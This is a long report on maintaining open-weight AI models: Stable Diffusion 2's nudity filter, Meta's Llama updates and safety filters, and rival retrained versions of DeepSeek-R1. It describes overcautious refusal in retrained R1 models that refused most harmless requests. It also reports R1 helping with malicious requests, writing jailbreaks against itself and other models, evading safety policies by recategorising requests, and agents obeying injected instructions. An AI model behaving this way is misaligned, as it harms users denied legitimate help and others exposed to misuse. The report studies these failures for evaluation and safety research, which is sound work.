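Some users called the filter censorship and said adults should decide for themselves what to generate. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Other users told the protesters not to panic, because someone would soon train the model on the missing material and the earlier versions still worked. Mostaque, who compared the model to a pizza base, also expected people to add what they wanted.

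Many complaints were unrelated to sex. Users of the earlier versions had learned to add "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", the name of a fantasy artist, to get dramatic pictures, but the phrase had little effect in 2.0. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* says that Stability AI had removed famous modern artists' names from the picture labels. Mostaque denied filtering out artists and blamed the new encoder. He said that OpenAI's training data had contained many artists and celebrities, while LAION's did not contain many. He had a reason to be guarded, since artists were complaining about copying, and he did not answer when The Verge asked whether legal risk had prompted the changes. Still, his explanation is more likely. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, also attributed the broken prompts to the encoder, and noted that telling the model what to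 leave out now worked very well.

The filter rejected so many harmless pictures of people that the model became worse at drawing people, which affected even users with no interest in pornography. Stability AI admitted this in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), which announced a new version 13 days after 2.0.

For version 2.1, Stability AI trained 2.0 further with the filter's cutoff raised from 0.1 to 0.98, which relaxed most of the safety fix before many users had tried it. The smaller of the two main models received 220,000 extra training steps on top of its earlier 1.4 million. In its announcement, Stability AI described the new filter as "less aggressive" and said that it still removed adult content. But at 0.98, an image that the classifier rated 97% likely to be unsafe could stay in the training set.

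### How much nudity remained

*Selective Amnesia* (2023), which proposes a way to make image models forget a subject, compared version 2.1 with version 1.4, a close relative of 1.5. Both models ran the same 4,703 prompts, from a standard set that tends to produce unsuitable images, and a program called NudeNet counted the exposed body parts in the output.

| Exposed body part | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 | Change |
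|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 295 | 154 | −48% |
| Buttocks | 40 | 24 | −40% |
| Female genitalia | 23 | 14 | −39% |
| Male genitalia | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| Belly | 171 | 124 | −27% |
| Armpits | 214 | 191 | −11% |

The small fall for armpits suggests that version 2.1 still generated plenty of people, but with more clothing. The filter probably caused much of the reduction in nudity, although the new encoder also processed the prompts differently. The most common kind of explicit nudity fell only by about half. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that version 2.0, which was trained with a stricter filter, could still generate nudity too.

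### How many users moved

Likes on Hugging Face are a rough measure of a model's popularity. In July 2024 Runway's page for version 1.5 had 11,100 likes, while Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1* had 3,790. By late September 2025 the page for 2.1 had 4,030, a gain of only about 240 in 14 months, although Runway had deleted the official copy of 1.5, its main rival, near the start of that period. People can like a model without using it and seldom take a like back, so likes measure interest better than use.

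Download figures also show that version 1.5 remained more popular than 2.1. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for 1.5. The two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face were 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in 2023, and together they had 5 million. SDXL therefore had about 2 million at most, and 2.1 had fewer. Even after Runway's deletion, the main copy of 1.5 alone had more than 2 million.

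Version 1.5 had become firmly established, as its derivatives show. Many users customise an image model with a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that adds a new style or subject without changing the original weights. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that 1.5 was the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai, the hub where people share most of them. Researchers still use 1.5 too, and *Adapters as Data* (November 2026) analysed a public collection of 64,974 LoRAs, each made to depict a particular person. The comparison was possible only because all of them fit the same derivative of 1.5.

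Some time after September 2025, Stability AI's official pages for versions 2.0 and 2.1 stopped opening. Users asked why on Hugging Face's forum but found no explanation. Microsoft still listed 2.1 in its model catalogue in March 2026, and other people offered copies. In a forum post titled *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one user who missed the model's colours and artistic look asked whether someone could bring it back, preferably "unfiltered".

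### Why most of them stayed

Stability AI changed the filter and the encoder in the same release, so the download figures can't show which change put users off. Other evidence helps to separate their effects.

The filter seems to have mattered most to people who wanted sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues report more than 179,345 search hits for sexual content linked to the 1.x models, more than 300,000 for SDXL, and 128 for 2.x. Version 2.1 had about a third as many likes as 1.5, but the 2.x models had less than a thousandth as many of these hits as the 1.x models, so general unpopularity is unlikely to explain the gap. The filter may therefore have made 2.x unattractive for this purpose but done little for the people such images harm, because those making the images could use other models. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 public derivatives built to imitate identifiable people,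 with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

For everyone else, the new encoder explains the loss of users at least as well as the filter does. Version 2.1 relaxed the filter and drew people better, but it kept the new encoder, so artists' names still did not work as before. If the filter had been the main obstacle, 2.1 should have won back more users. However, some people may have given up on the 2.x line during its first two weeks and never tried 2.1, which would weaken this argument.

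Incompatible add-ons probably became an important reason to stay with 1.5 only later. A LoRA made for 1.5 adjusts that model's weights, so it doesn't fit 2.0, whose weights Stability AI trained from scratch. A user of the fast.ai forum joked in *Stable Diffusion v2* about having just spent about five hours fine-tuning 1.5, but in November 2022 few people had much work to lose. DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a model a new face, was two months old, and Civitai had just opened. Users who stayed with 1.5 for other reasons then made thousands of add-ons for it, and each one made switching less attractive.

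Add-ons for 1.5 do not work with SDXL either, yet SDXL became the second most popular Stable Diffusion model. Its users evidently thought the better pictures were worth starting again without them. Version 2.0 also made better pictures, according to Stability AI, but many users looked first for what it could no longer do.

### LAION-5B and its cleaned replacement

Stability AI filtered its training images more than a year before the Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B contained links to sexual images of children. The 1.x and 2.x models were all trained on subsets of that index. The strict filter used for 2.0 may have excluded many of the abuse images along with other pornography, but it was not designed to identify them, and Stability AI used a much weaker filter for the further training that produced 2.1.

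Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned index that LAION published in August 2024, could not repair any of these models, because a model does not use the index when it generates an image. During training, each picture made small changes to a great many weights, and deleting the link to the picture does not undo them. A developer can train a new model on the cleaned index, but users then face the same choice they faced with 2.0.

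Cleaning the index also doesn't resolve Mostaque's original worry. If the index still contains legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children, a model trained on it may be able to combine the two. Preventing that requires a broader filter, like the one that made 2.0 worse at drawing people.

### How far the case resembles ksh2020

Both ksh2020 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 combined real improvements with changes that disrupted users' habits. A prompt naming Rutkowski that stopped working was a smaller loss than a server that would not start, but in both cases users had relied on behaviour that nobody had promised to keep.

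Distributions installed ksh2020 as an ordinary update, so some people got it without choosing it, and its critics needed AT&T to restore the older code at the official address. Stable Diffusion users, by contrast, picked their own model files, so they could reject 2.0 by keeping the version they had. Stability AI could not have replaced 1.5 at its official address, because that page belonged to Runway.

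Dekker also gave KornShell's users a compromise by adding ksh2020's useful fixes to the 2012 code one at a time and leaving out the unwanted changes. Stable Diffusion's users mostly lacked this option because nobody can copy a training filter into an existing model in the same way.

The nearest equivalent is the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which trains an existing model to stop drawing a chosen subject. Its developers applied it to nudity and compared the results with version 1.4. It removed more nudity than the filtered training of 2.0 did, without the expense of training a new model. The developers were testing their own method, but *Selective Amnesia* reports a similar result for a different one. A repaired 1.4 would keep the encoder and most of the prompts that users knew, which would remove one of the main reasons for refusing 2.0.

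A successor trained on filtered images would appeal only to people who did not want sexual images, and others could restore the model's ability to make them. Mostaque said that removing something from a trained model is difficult and that adding it is much easier. Hawkins and colleagues found that a user can teach a model to depict a particular person with 20 pictures and about 15 minutes of training on a well-equipped home computer.

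## Llama: what support consisted of and what remains since Meta changed course

Meta supported its open-weight language models for longer and in more ways than Stability AI, which tried to make its image generator safer with one new version that most users didn't adopt. Between February 2023 and April 2025, Meta released four generations of Llama, along with safety tools and corrections to files it had already published. In April 2026 it introduced a closed model, Muse Spark, to run its own chatbots instead. When a reporter asked about Llama's future, Meta promised only that people could still download the existing models.

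### What Meta provided after a release

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In the model card, Meta called it a static model, meaning it does not learn from use, and added: "Future versions of the tuned models will be released as we improve model safety". The tuned models are the ones Meta had trained further to hold conversations and refuse dangerous requests. Meta made the same promise for Llama 3.1 that July, in a passage that NVIDIA reproduces in its catalogue.

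The promise was weaker for the next generation. In the model card *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), Meta wrote only that future versions "may be released as we improve model behavior". This may be only a change of wording, but behaviour covers more than safety. In the same card, Meta describes training Llama 4 to refuse fewer harmless requests and sound less preachy.

Meta followed Llama 3 with 3.1 in July 2024, 3.2 in September, 3.3 in December and Llama 4 in April 2025. New versions also gave users reasons to upgrade that were unrelated to safety, and few would turn down a safety fix that came with a large improvement in performance. On one coding test, Meta measured a score of 81.7 for the larger Llama 3 chat model, compared with 25.6 for the Llama 2 model of the same size.

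The smaller of the two Llama 4 models has 109 billion weights in total, so someone running the 8-billion-weight model on a home computer could not simply switch to it. For people with modest machines, the last new Llama versions were the small models of 2024.

Meta also supplied filters, which an operator runs beside the model. Llama Guard is a language model that checks each request before it reaches Llama and each answer before it reaches the user. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to manipulate the model's output, and Code Shield looks for insecure code in the answers. Filters are convenient for delivering safety fixes because Meta can improve them without changing Llama's weights, and they also work with derivatives and other companies' models. But the operator has to install them, pay for the extra computing and keep them on. Meta tested Llama 4 with Llama Guard 3, so an operator who downloads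 only the weights has a less protected system than the one Meta tested.

The Llama 3 model card lists four channels for user reports: a public issue list on GitHub for faults in the model, a form for risky output, a page for security bugs, and an email address for misuse and licence violations. Meta also paid people for reporting flaws through a bug bounty programme. A good report could improve the next version, but the person who sent it would have to switch to that version to benefit.

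Meta was not obliged to do any of this. Under the licence, it supplies Llama "as is", without any warranty, and the operator takes on the risks of using it.

### How a change travels on a model hub

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. The weights take up nearly all the space. Smaller files hold the settings, the tokenizer (which prepares text for the model) and the chat template (the layout in which software must present a conversation). When someone with access changes a file, Hugging Face saves a new revision of the folder with its own identifier, and anyone can still download earlier revisions.

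Most software loads a model by its repository name. Meta's sample code for Llama 3 gives that name without a revision, so the software fetches the newest files from the hub when it loads the model. A programmer can instead pin the model to one revision, which the software will keep using whatever Meta does to the repository. npm users have the same choice between fixed and floating versions. Pinning protects a business from changes it hasn't tested and from an attacker who takes over the repository, but it also keeps out fixes.

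| How the operator runs the model | What happens when the developer changes the official repository |
|---|---|
| Loads it by name, with an internet connection | The software fetches the new files the next time it loads the model |
| Loads a pinned revision | Nothing, until someone edits the revision in the code |
| Runs a saved copy offline | Nothing, until someone copies the new files across |
| Runs a quantised or converted copy | Nothing, until the person who made the copy makes it again and the operator downloads it |
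| Uses a hosted service | Nothing, until the hosting company replaces its copy, which changes the model for all its customers |

Even the operator in the first row receives only changes made to that one repository. Meta put each new version of Llama in a separate repository, so software that loads Llama 3 does not switch to Llama 3.1 automatically. Someone has to change the repository name in the code, accept another licence and test the result.

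The security company Protect AI lists 20 revisions of the repository for the smaller Llama 3 chat model in *meta-llama / Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct*. The first three created the repository and uploaded the files. Of the other 17, six changed the settings, tokenizer or chat template, and eleven changed the documentation, sample code or licence label. Judging by their descriptions, none of the 17 replaced the weights. Operators who followed the newest revision automatically got small technical corrections, but the safety improvements Meta had promised were in other repositories.

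One of the eleven added a link to the model's next version, which was a sensible notice but could reach only people or programs that looked at the page again.

Hosting companies can spare their customers most of this work. Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, which covers a service it runs with the data company Databricks, records that Llama 3.3 70B replaced Llama 3.1 70B there on 11 December 2024, within a week of the newer model's release. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) told users of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, that from 30 May the company would automatically send their requests to K2.6. Those users got the new model without changing their code, but at a higher price.

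### Two small faults in Llama 3

Within days of Llama 3's release, users ran into two faults outside the weights that made the model look worse than it was. Almost everyone who noticed the faults wanted them fixed, so they are a good test of how well corrections spread when nobody objects.

The first fault was that Llama 3's chat models could keep writing after finishing an answer. One user complained that Llama 3 "will not shut up". A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces a marker that the software treats as a signal to stop. Llama 3's chat models end each answer with an end-of-turn marker, but Meta's settings file, `generation_config.json`, listed only the marker for the end of a whole text. Software that relied on the file therefore did not stop at the end of the answer, and the model went on to write the user's next message as well.

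Meta had described a workaround in the model card, in which programmers listed both markers in their own code. On the hub, the user abhi-db proposed a simpler fix (*Update generation_config.json*). If Meta added the second marker to the settings file, everyone who loaded the model would get the correction without writing any extra code. The hub stores each proposal as a separate revision, so abhi-db could post sample code that loaded the corrected version before Meta had accepted it. Meta then merged the change and thanked abhi-db.

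That repaired one repository, but the larger chat model had the same fault in its own copy of the file and needed a separate proposal, also called *Update generation_config.json*. People who had made quantised copies from the original files had copied the fault too. In *Fix eos_token_id in config.json*, posted on the page of one such copy, hypocoristique asked the owner to adopt a related correction that Meta had made two days earlier. Another volunteer published just the corrected settings file, which people could put in the folder with their existing weights, much quicker than downloading the model again.

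Meta's corrected file didn't fix the fault for some users, because the program that ran the model had its own settings. In abhi-db's thread, users of a popular chat program reported that they also had to untick an option that hid special markers, and one had to type in the stop signal by hand.

The second fault was in such a program. Many people run models on ordinary computers with llama.cpp, a free program that volunteers maintain. It needs the model in GGUF format, which packs the weights, tokenizer and settings into one file. Someone has to convert the developer's files to this format, and usually quantises the weights at the same time.

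A language model's tokenizer cuts text into chunks by a fixed rule, then combines the characters in each chunk into tokens, the units the model learned from in training. Llama 3's rule, for example, cuts a long number into groups of at most three digits. llama.cpp did not yet follow this rule, so it sometimes gave the model combinations of tokens that were rare or absent in its training. The model still answered, but less well, and a user could easily blame Meta.

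llama.cpp's lead developer, ggerganov (2024), made the correction in *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support*, and was working on it by 26 April, eight days after the model's release. The conversion tool now wrote the name of the right cutting rule into each new GGUF file, and llama.cpp looked up that name and followed the rule. Files converted earlier contained no name, so llama.cpp used a default rule for them and printed a warning. A user quoted it in *Warning message*: "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!", followed by advice to regenerate the model. Users with older files therefore needed both an updated program and a newly converted file.

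Volunteers had to supply those files one at a time. The llama.cpp team's web conversion tool also kept producing faulty files until hus960 asked the team to rebuild it (in *improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support*). A llama.cpp contributor told the owner of one set of files that the set still had the fault (JohannesGaessler, in *GGUF files have tokenizer issues*). In another case, an uploader agreed to make a user new files that day, forgot, and replaced the old ones after a reminder (skruse, in *It seems the quants were created before the BPE pre-tokenizer fix?*). At least one uploader put a corrected file in a new repository with "BPE-fix" in its name, where software set to load an older repository would not find it.

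These threads record individual repairs. They can't show how many operators downloaded the new files, or how many still run the old ones.

The warning reached people whom the hub could not, because it came with the program and appeared even when an operator ran a saved file offline. But it worked only because the old files happened to lack a label that the new program checked for. If Meta had found that Llama 3's weights gave dangerous medical advice, the faulty files would have had all the right labels, and llama.cpp would have loaded them without a warning unless its developers had added a list of known bad versions.

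Correcting the weights would also have taken more work than changing a settings file, because uploaders would have had to quantise every size again and people with fine-tuned derivatives would have had to repeat their training.

### From Llama to Muse

Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, recalls that critics dismissed Llama 4 as a dud and that Meta admitted using special unreleased versions of the model to raise its published test scores. Meta reorganised its AI work in the summer of 2025 under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

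On 8 April 2026 the unit presented its first model, Muse Spark, but Meta did not release the weights. It used the model in its own apps and offered a private preview to selected partners, so outsiders had less access to Muse Spark than to competitors' paid models. Meta hoped to open later versions. According to *Life After Llama*, the decision to withhold the weights worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

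When VentureBeat asked Meta what would happen to Llama, a spokesperson replied, "Our current Llama models will continue to be available as open source". VentureBeat noted that this did not answer the question about future models. The reply also did not mention repairs to the current models.

Four months later Meta returned to open weights, but under the Muse name instead of Llama. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models trained on the output of Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). It also announced that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Earlier in the year it had kept Muse Spark closed, citing safety concerns. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta's board would have authority over the safety criteria for future releases.

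Muse Glimmer may help some people whose hardware couldn't run Llama 4, since it runs on a PC with a single graphics card. But it is a different model, so it doesn't help operators who stay with Llama 3.

This evidence doesn't justify calling Llama abandoned. That same August, the company's developer site (Meta's *Llama 4*) still offered Llama 3 and Llama 4 for download, along with their documentation, the filters and the Llama Defenders Program, and its menu listed them beside the Muse models. New Llama versions did stop, with none appearing between April 2025 and November 2026, but Miller and colleagues required a longer period of inactivity than that before counting even an npm package as abandoned.

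AT&T's notice made KornShell's support status clear to users, but Llama's users have no such statement. Meta could help them by adding a sentence to each model's page on whether the company will still fix faults and which newer model it recommends.

### Which versions people still run

Nobody has a register of deployed copies, so every estimate comes from something easier to count.

Hub downloads are the most accessible measure. Hugging Face showed 66,307 downloads in a month for the Llama 3 70B chat model in mid-2026, more than two years after its release. By then Meta had published two newer models of the same size, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, so people downloading the older model had replacements that would fit their machines. But the figure is a poor measure of how many copies are running. A testing system that downloads the model for every run may add hundreds of downloads, while a company that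 saved the weights in 2024 and has used them daily since adds none. The count also leaves out GGUF files and other copies in other people's repositories.

Cumulative totals are even less useful. VentureBeat reports, without giving a source, that Llama had reached 1.2 billion downloads by early 2026 and averaged about a million a day. That average is roughly the total divided by the 1,100 or so days since the first release, so it would look much the same if downloads had fallen sharply in the final months. Neither figure shows how many downloads were of a two-year-old version rather than a new one.

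Hosting companies' catalogues show which Llama versions customers could still choose. Cloudflare served Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B well into 2026 and scheduled their removal for 30 May. DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2026) lists 18 August as the end date for Llama 3.3 70B and recommends Llama 4 Maverick, the larger Llama 4 model, as a replacement. Groq, another host, had already shut down Maverick on 9 March. The catalogues do not show how many customers used each model, and a host's removal of a model does not affect private copies.

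Several hosts replaced Llama with other companies' models. Groq recommended OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of Maverick, and Databricks recommended the same model when it retired the largest Llama 3.1 model in February 2026. Groq also shut down Llama Guard 4, one of Meta's safety filters, and suggested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead. It emailed users about that change more than three weeks in advance.

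Internet scans come closer to counting running copies. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or in an office, answers requests over a network, and some owners leave it open to the whole internet by mistake. Researchers can find these open servers and list the models stored on them. This method finds old and quantised copies that stopped appearing in download counts long ago. It misses every machine behind a firewall, where careful operators would put theirs, so the sample leans towards careless owners. Finding a model on a server also does not show that anyone uses it.

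A falling download count can therefore mean that operators have moved to a safer version, or only that they already have a copy of the old one. Someone would have to ask operators what they run to find out which.

### What an outside maintainer would lack

If Meta did stop correcting Llama, others could legally carry on. The licence lets people copy, modify and redistribute the models, and they own the changes they make. Meta can end the licence for someone who breaks its terms, but cannot withdraw it merely because it has lost interest in Llama. The main exception is that any company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the version must ask for permission.

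The licence also sets rules for naming, which caused so much trouble for KornShell. The name of any published model made from Llama 4 has to begin with "Llama", and one made from Llama 3 has to begin with "Llama 3". A volunteer's repaired version would sound much like an official one, so users would have to check which account published it. Only Meta can publish in Meta's own repositories. A volunteer can propose a change there, as abhi-db did, but someone with access has to accept it.

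Volunteers can do much of the useful work without anything Meta has withheld. They have already corrected settings, reconverted files and fixed the programs that run Llama, and they can also fine-tune the weights.

Volunteers can't rebuild Llama. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, finds that Meta's repository for Llama 4 contains code for running the model but none for training it. Meta used its own training libraries. It trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens of public text and then on over 10 million human-annotated examples, and it published neither collection. Some of the data for Llama 4 came from public Facebook and Instagram posts and from people's conversations with Meta's assistant, which volunteers could not gather again. Even if a volunteer group had all the data and code, it would need almost nine months on a thousand of the processors Meta used to match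 the 6.4 million hours of processor time that went into training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Rebuilding the model matters mainly for faults that come from the training data. For most other faults, the bigger problem for an outside maintainer would be the lack of Meta's tests. Meta describes internal benchmarks for needless refusals, its own sets of hostile prompts, and teams of specialists who probe for dangerous answers. A volunteer who fine-tuned Llama to stop one kind of bad advice could check that the advice had stopped, but would have few ways to find out what else had changed.

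An outside maintainer would also have trouble getting reports of faults. The GitHub issue list is public, but reports sent through the form for risky output, the security page or the email address go to Meta. The maintainer would not see earlier reports sent that way, and users who found a new danger would probably keep reporting it to Meta, the company named on the model card.

Hosting companies are the obvious candidates to take over maintenance because they have the processors, staff and paying customers, but so far they have preferred to switch models. No particular fault prompted the retirements at Groq and Databricks, so they don't show what a host would do about a dangerous one. Still, switching to a newer free model from another developer will usually cost less than repairing an old Llama. Operators who have built a product on their own fine-tuned version and cannot easily move have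 the strongest reason to maintain it, much like the owners of old KornShell scripts. They can repair their own copies but have little reason to publish the repairs.

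## DeepSeek-R1: rival modified versions made by other organisations

Hosting companies have mostly replaced old Llama models instead of repairing them, but several organisations have retrained DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. By September, Perplexity, Microsoft, a group of Chinese researchers, and Huawei working with Zhejiang University had each released a modified version. Perplexity and Microsoft trained R1 to answer political questions it had refused, while Huawei and Zhejiang University trained it to refuse more political questions.

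KornShell's forks appeared after its authors had left, but DeepSeek was still active and released its own update to R1 that May. Other organisations modified R1 because the published version did not suit their purposes.

### The filter that downloaded copies lack

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. The full model has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also released several much smaller models that it had trained on R1's output, a process called distillation.

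R1 had little training in refusing dangerous requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, found that R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. The study also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta.

People who used DeepSeek's own service had more protection than those who downloaded the weights, because the service has a filter that runs outside the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes this filter. Software compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety standards, and the service can then retract the exchange.

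DeepSeek measured the filter's effect with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. The filter reduced the share of unsafe responses from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised the share of refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, it raised R1's safety score from 35.0 to 89.3. DeepSeek says the unfiltered score was low partly because R1 would print copyrighted song lyrics on request. That score rose to 58.0 when the company judged only the final answers, because much of the objectionable text was in R1's reasoning.

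DeepSeek advised anyone offering R1 as a service to build a similar filter. The organisations that made modified versions changed the model's weights instead, so every copy of those versions includes the changes.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a modified version of R1, on 18 February 2025. It considered R1's political censorship to be the fault that needed fixing. R1 refused to discuss many subjects that are sensitive in China, or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* points out that this could also spoil answers to ordinary business questions, such as how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

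Perplexity had a commercial reason to modify R1, which it wanted to use in its own products. In a blog post quoted by eWeek, it said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". It repaired its copy for its own use and also published it.

Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected some 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages, according to the *R1 1776* entry in There's AI For That, a directory of AI tools. The company then trained R1 further on answers that included their reasoning steps. To test the result, it used more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects, and people and other language models judged whether each answer was evasive or sanitised. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the new version did as well as R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

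### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft wanted to remove the same political refusals and make R1 safer. It trained R1 on about 350,000 of its own examples, in many languages, covering topics where people had reported bias. It added 110,000 examples about safety and refusal from Tulu 3, a public training collection. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to the catalogue entry for Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*.

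Microsoft tested the political repair with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, says that the new model "blocked 99.3%" of them, but this is evidently a slip for "unblocked", since the card presents the figure as a success. R1 1776 did equally well on this test, though Microsoft rated its own model's answers more relevant to the questions.

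Microsoft's model did better than both R1 and R1 1776 on the test of harmful content, which used 320 requests from HarmBench. Some requests concerned copyright, one of R1's known weaknesses, so part of the gain may come from refusing to reproduce material such as song lyrics rather than refusing to help with weapons or crime.

Microsoft also found that Perplexity's version, R1 1776, had become significantly worse at a set of mathematics problems in Chinese, although Perplexity had reported no loss of ability. Both findings may be correct, because a test in one language can miss damage in another. Microsoft's model reasoned about as well as the original R1 and slightly better than R1 1776.

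Microsoft judged a competitor's model against its own, using a relevance score it had devised. Still, the loss in Chinese appeared on a published test that others can repeat.

### RealSafe-R1

Researchers at three Chinese universities and the company RealAI trained versions of R1 to refuse more malicious requests. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to correct R1's tendency to help with such requests, especially when a user disguised them. They retrained the distilled models, which have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, but not the full R1.

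The researchers noticed that R1 often mentioned the risks of a request in its reasoning and then helped anyway, so they gave it harmful prompts from two public collections with an instruction to refuse clearly whenever it noticed an obvious risk. They had first tried giving it detailed safety policies, but R1 sometimes got round them by putting a dangerous request in a more lenient category. After discarding every response without a clear refusal, they had 15,000 examples, 5,000 of which refused jailbreak prompts. They trained each distilled model on the whole set once.

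Zhang and colleagues then tested the models with requests they should refuse and with 250 harmless ones meant to expose excessive caution. The table shows how often each model fully refused a harmless request, and how harmful its responses were under PAIR, a method that automatically rewords requests to get past refusals. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Model size (weights) | Harmless requests refused, before | After | Harm score under PAIR, before | After |
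|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.0% | 72.0% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 7 billion | 8.4% | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 8 billion | 6.8% | 35.6% | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 4.8% | 23.6% | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 32 billion | 4.8% | 18.8% | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The training clearly made the models harder to misuse, but the 7-billion-weight model also refused almost nine in ten harmless requests. Many people would find it useless for any question that sounded risky. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on harmless requests as a "slight increase" in refusals, which is far too mild for this model. The largest model remained usable but was far from secure, since it fully complied with 31.8% of harmful requests taken from real conversations, down from 49.8%.

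The paper's title claims safety "without compromising reasoning capability", which is nearly true. The 32-billion-weight model scored 3.5 points lower on a test of 30 competition mathematics problems, a difference of about one problem. All five models became slightly worse at programming. Four models' average scores on the general tests still rose, but those averages included a truthfulness test on which all five models improved by three to eight points.

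### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025 Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and AI chips, and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe. The faults it was meant to correct included politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to crime. According to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before companies release them to the public. A stricter R1 would therefore be useful to Chinese companies building public services on it. DeepSeek apparently had no part in the project.

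Zhejiang University and Huawei based their training examples for DeepSeek-R1-Safe on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", according to their introduction to the model, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*. The examples were in Chinese and English, and each contained safe reasoning and a safe answer. The developers trained the full R1 on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour they wanted. Huawei used 1,000 of its Ascend chips for the work.

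Huawei reported that the model was nearly 100% successful against 14 kinds of common harmful requests (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*). The rate fell to 40% when users disguised a request through role play or code. The overall score was 83%, which Huawei said was 8% to 15% better than R1 and a model from Alibaba, so by that test the unmodified R1 already blocked most harmful requests. Huawei put the loss of general performance at less than 1%.

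These numbers cover both political and dangerous questions, so they cannot show how much of the improvement would count as safety outside China. Perplexity would have counted some of these refusals as failures.

### One request, two correct answers

Political and criminal requests can also be hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues illustrate R1's fault with a request from a user whose organisation wants to hold a large event without the police finding out. R1's reasoning included the possibility that the user was avoiding surveillance or political repression, and its answer suggested encrypted messages and private invitations. The researchers present this as help with an illegal plan, but a developer worried about censorship could call it a good answer, because in some countries the event might be a peaceful protest.

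DeepSeek's filter has the same ambiguity. Its eleven standards prohibit instructions for making weapons, but they also require answers to comply with "local policies" and forbid advice on getting round network restrictions. An operator in another country might want the weapons rule without the other two.

Someone searching a model hub for a safer R1 could find both RealSafe-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Safe, but would have to read the documentation, not just the names, to learn that political sensitivity was one of the second model's targets. According to the card for *RealSafe-R1-7B*, the model keeps its original capabilities, but in the researchers' own test, it refused most harmless requests that sounded risky.

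### DeepSeek's own updates

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an improved version of R1, on 28 May 2025. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 70% to 87.5%, according to NVIDIA (2025), so users had a good reason to switch.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the original R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three, but it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Software agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

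The announcement is openly partisan. It quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates" and credits the president's policies for the evaluation. But CAISI is not the only source for the security finding. Chinese researchers also found the original R1 models easy to jailbreak, as the RealSafe figures show.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 update improved reasoning, and perhaps security, but increased the political censorship that Perplexity's version had reduced. In December 2025 CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored of the Chinese models it had tested, which included the original R1. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points that the testers looked for. Users therefore had to choose between R1-0528's stronger reasoning and R1 1776's franker answers, unless someone repeated Perplexity's changes on the new model.

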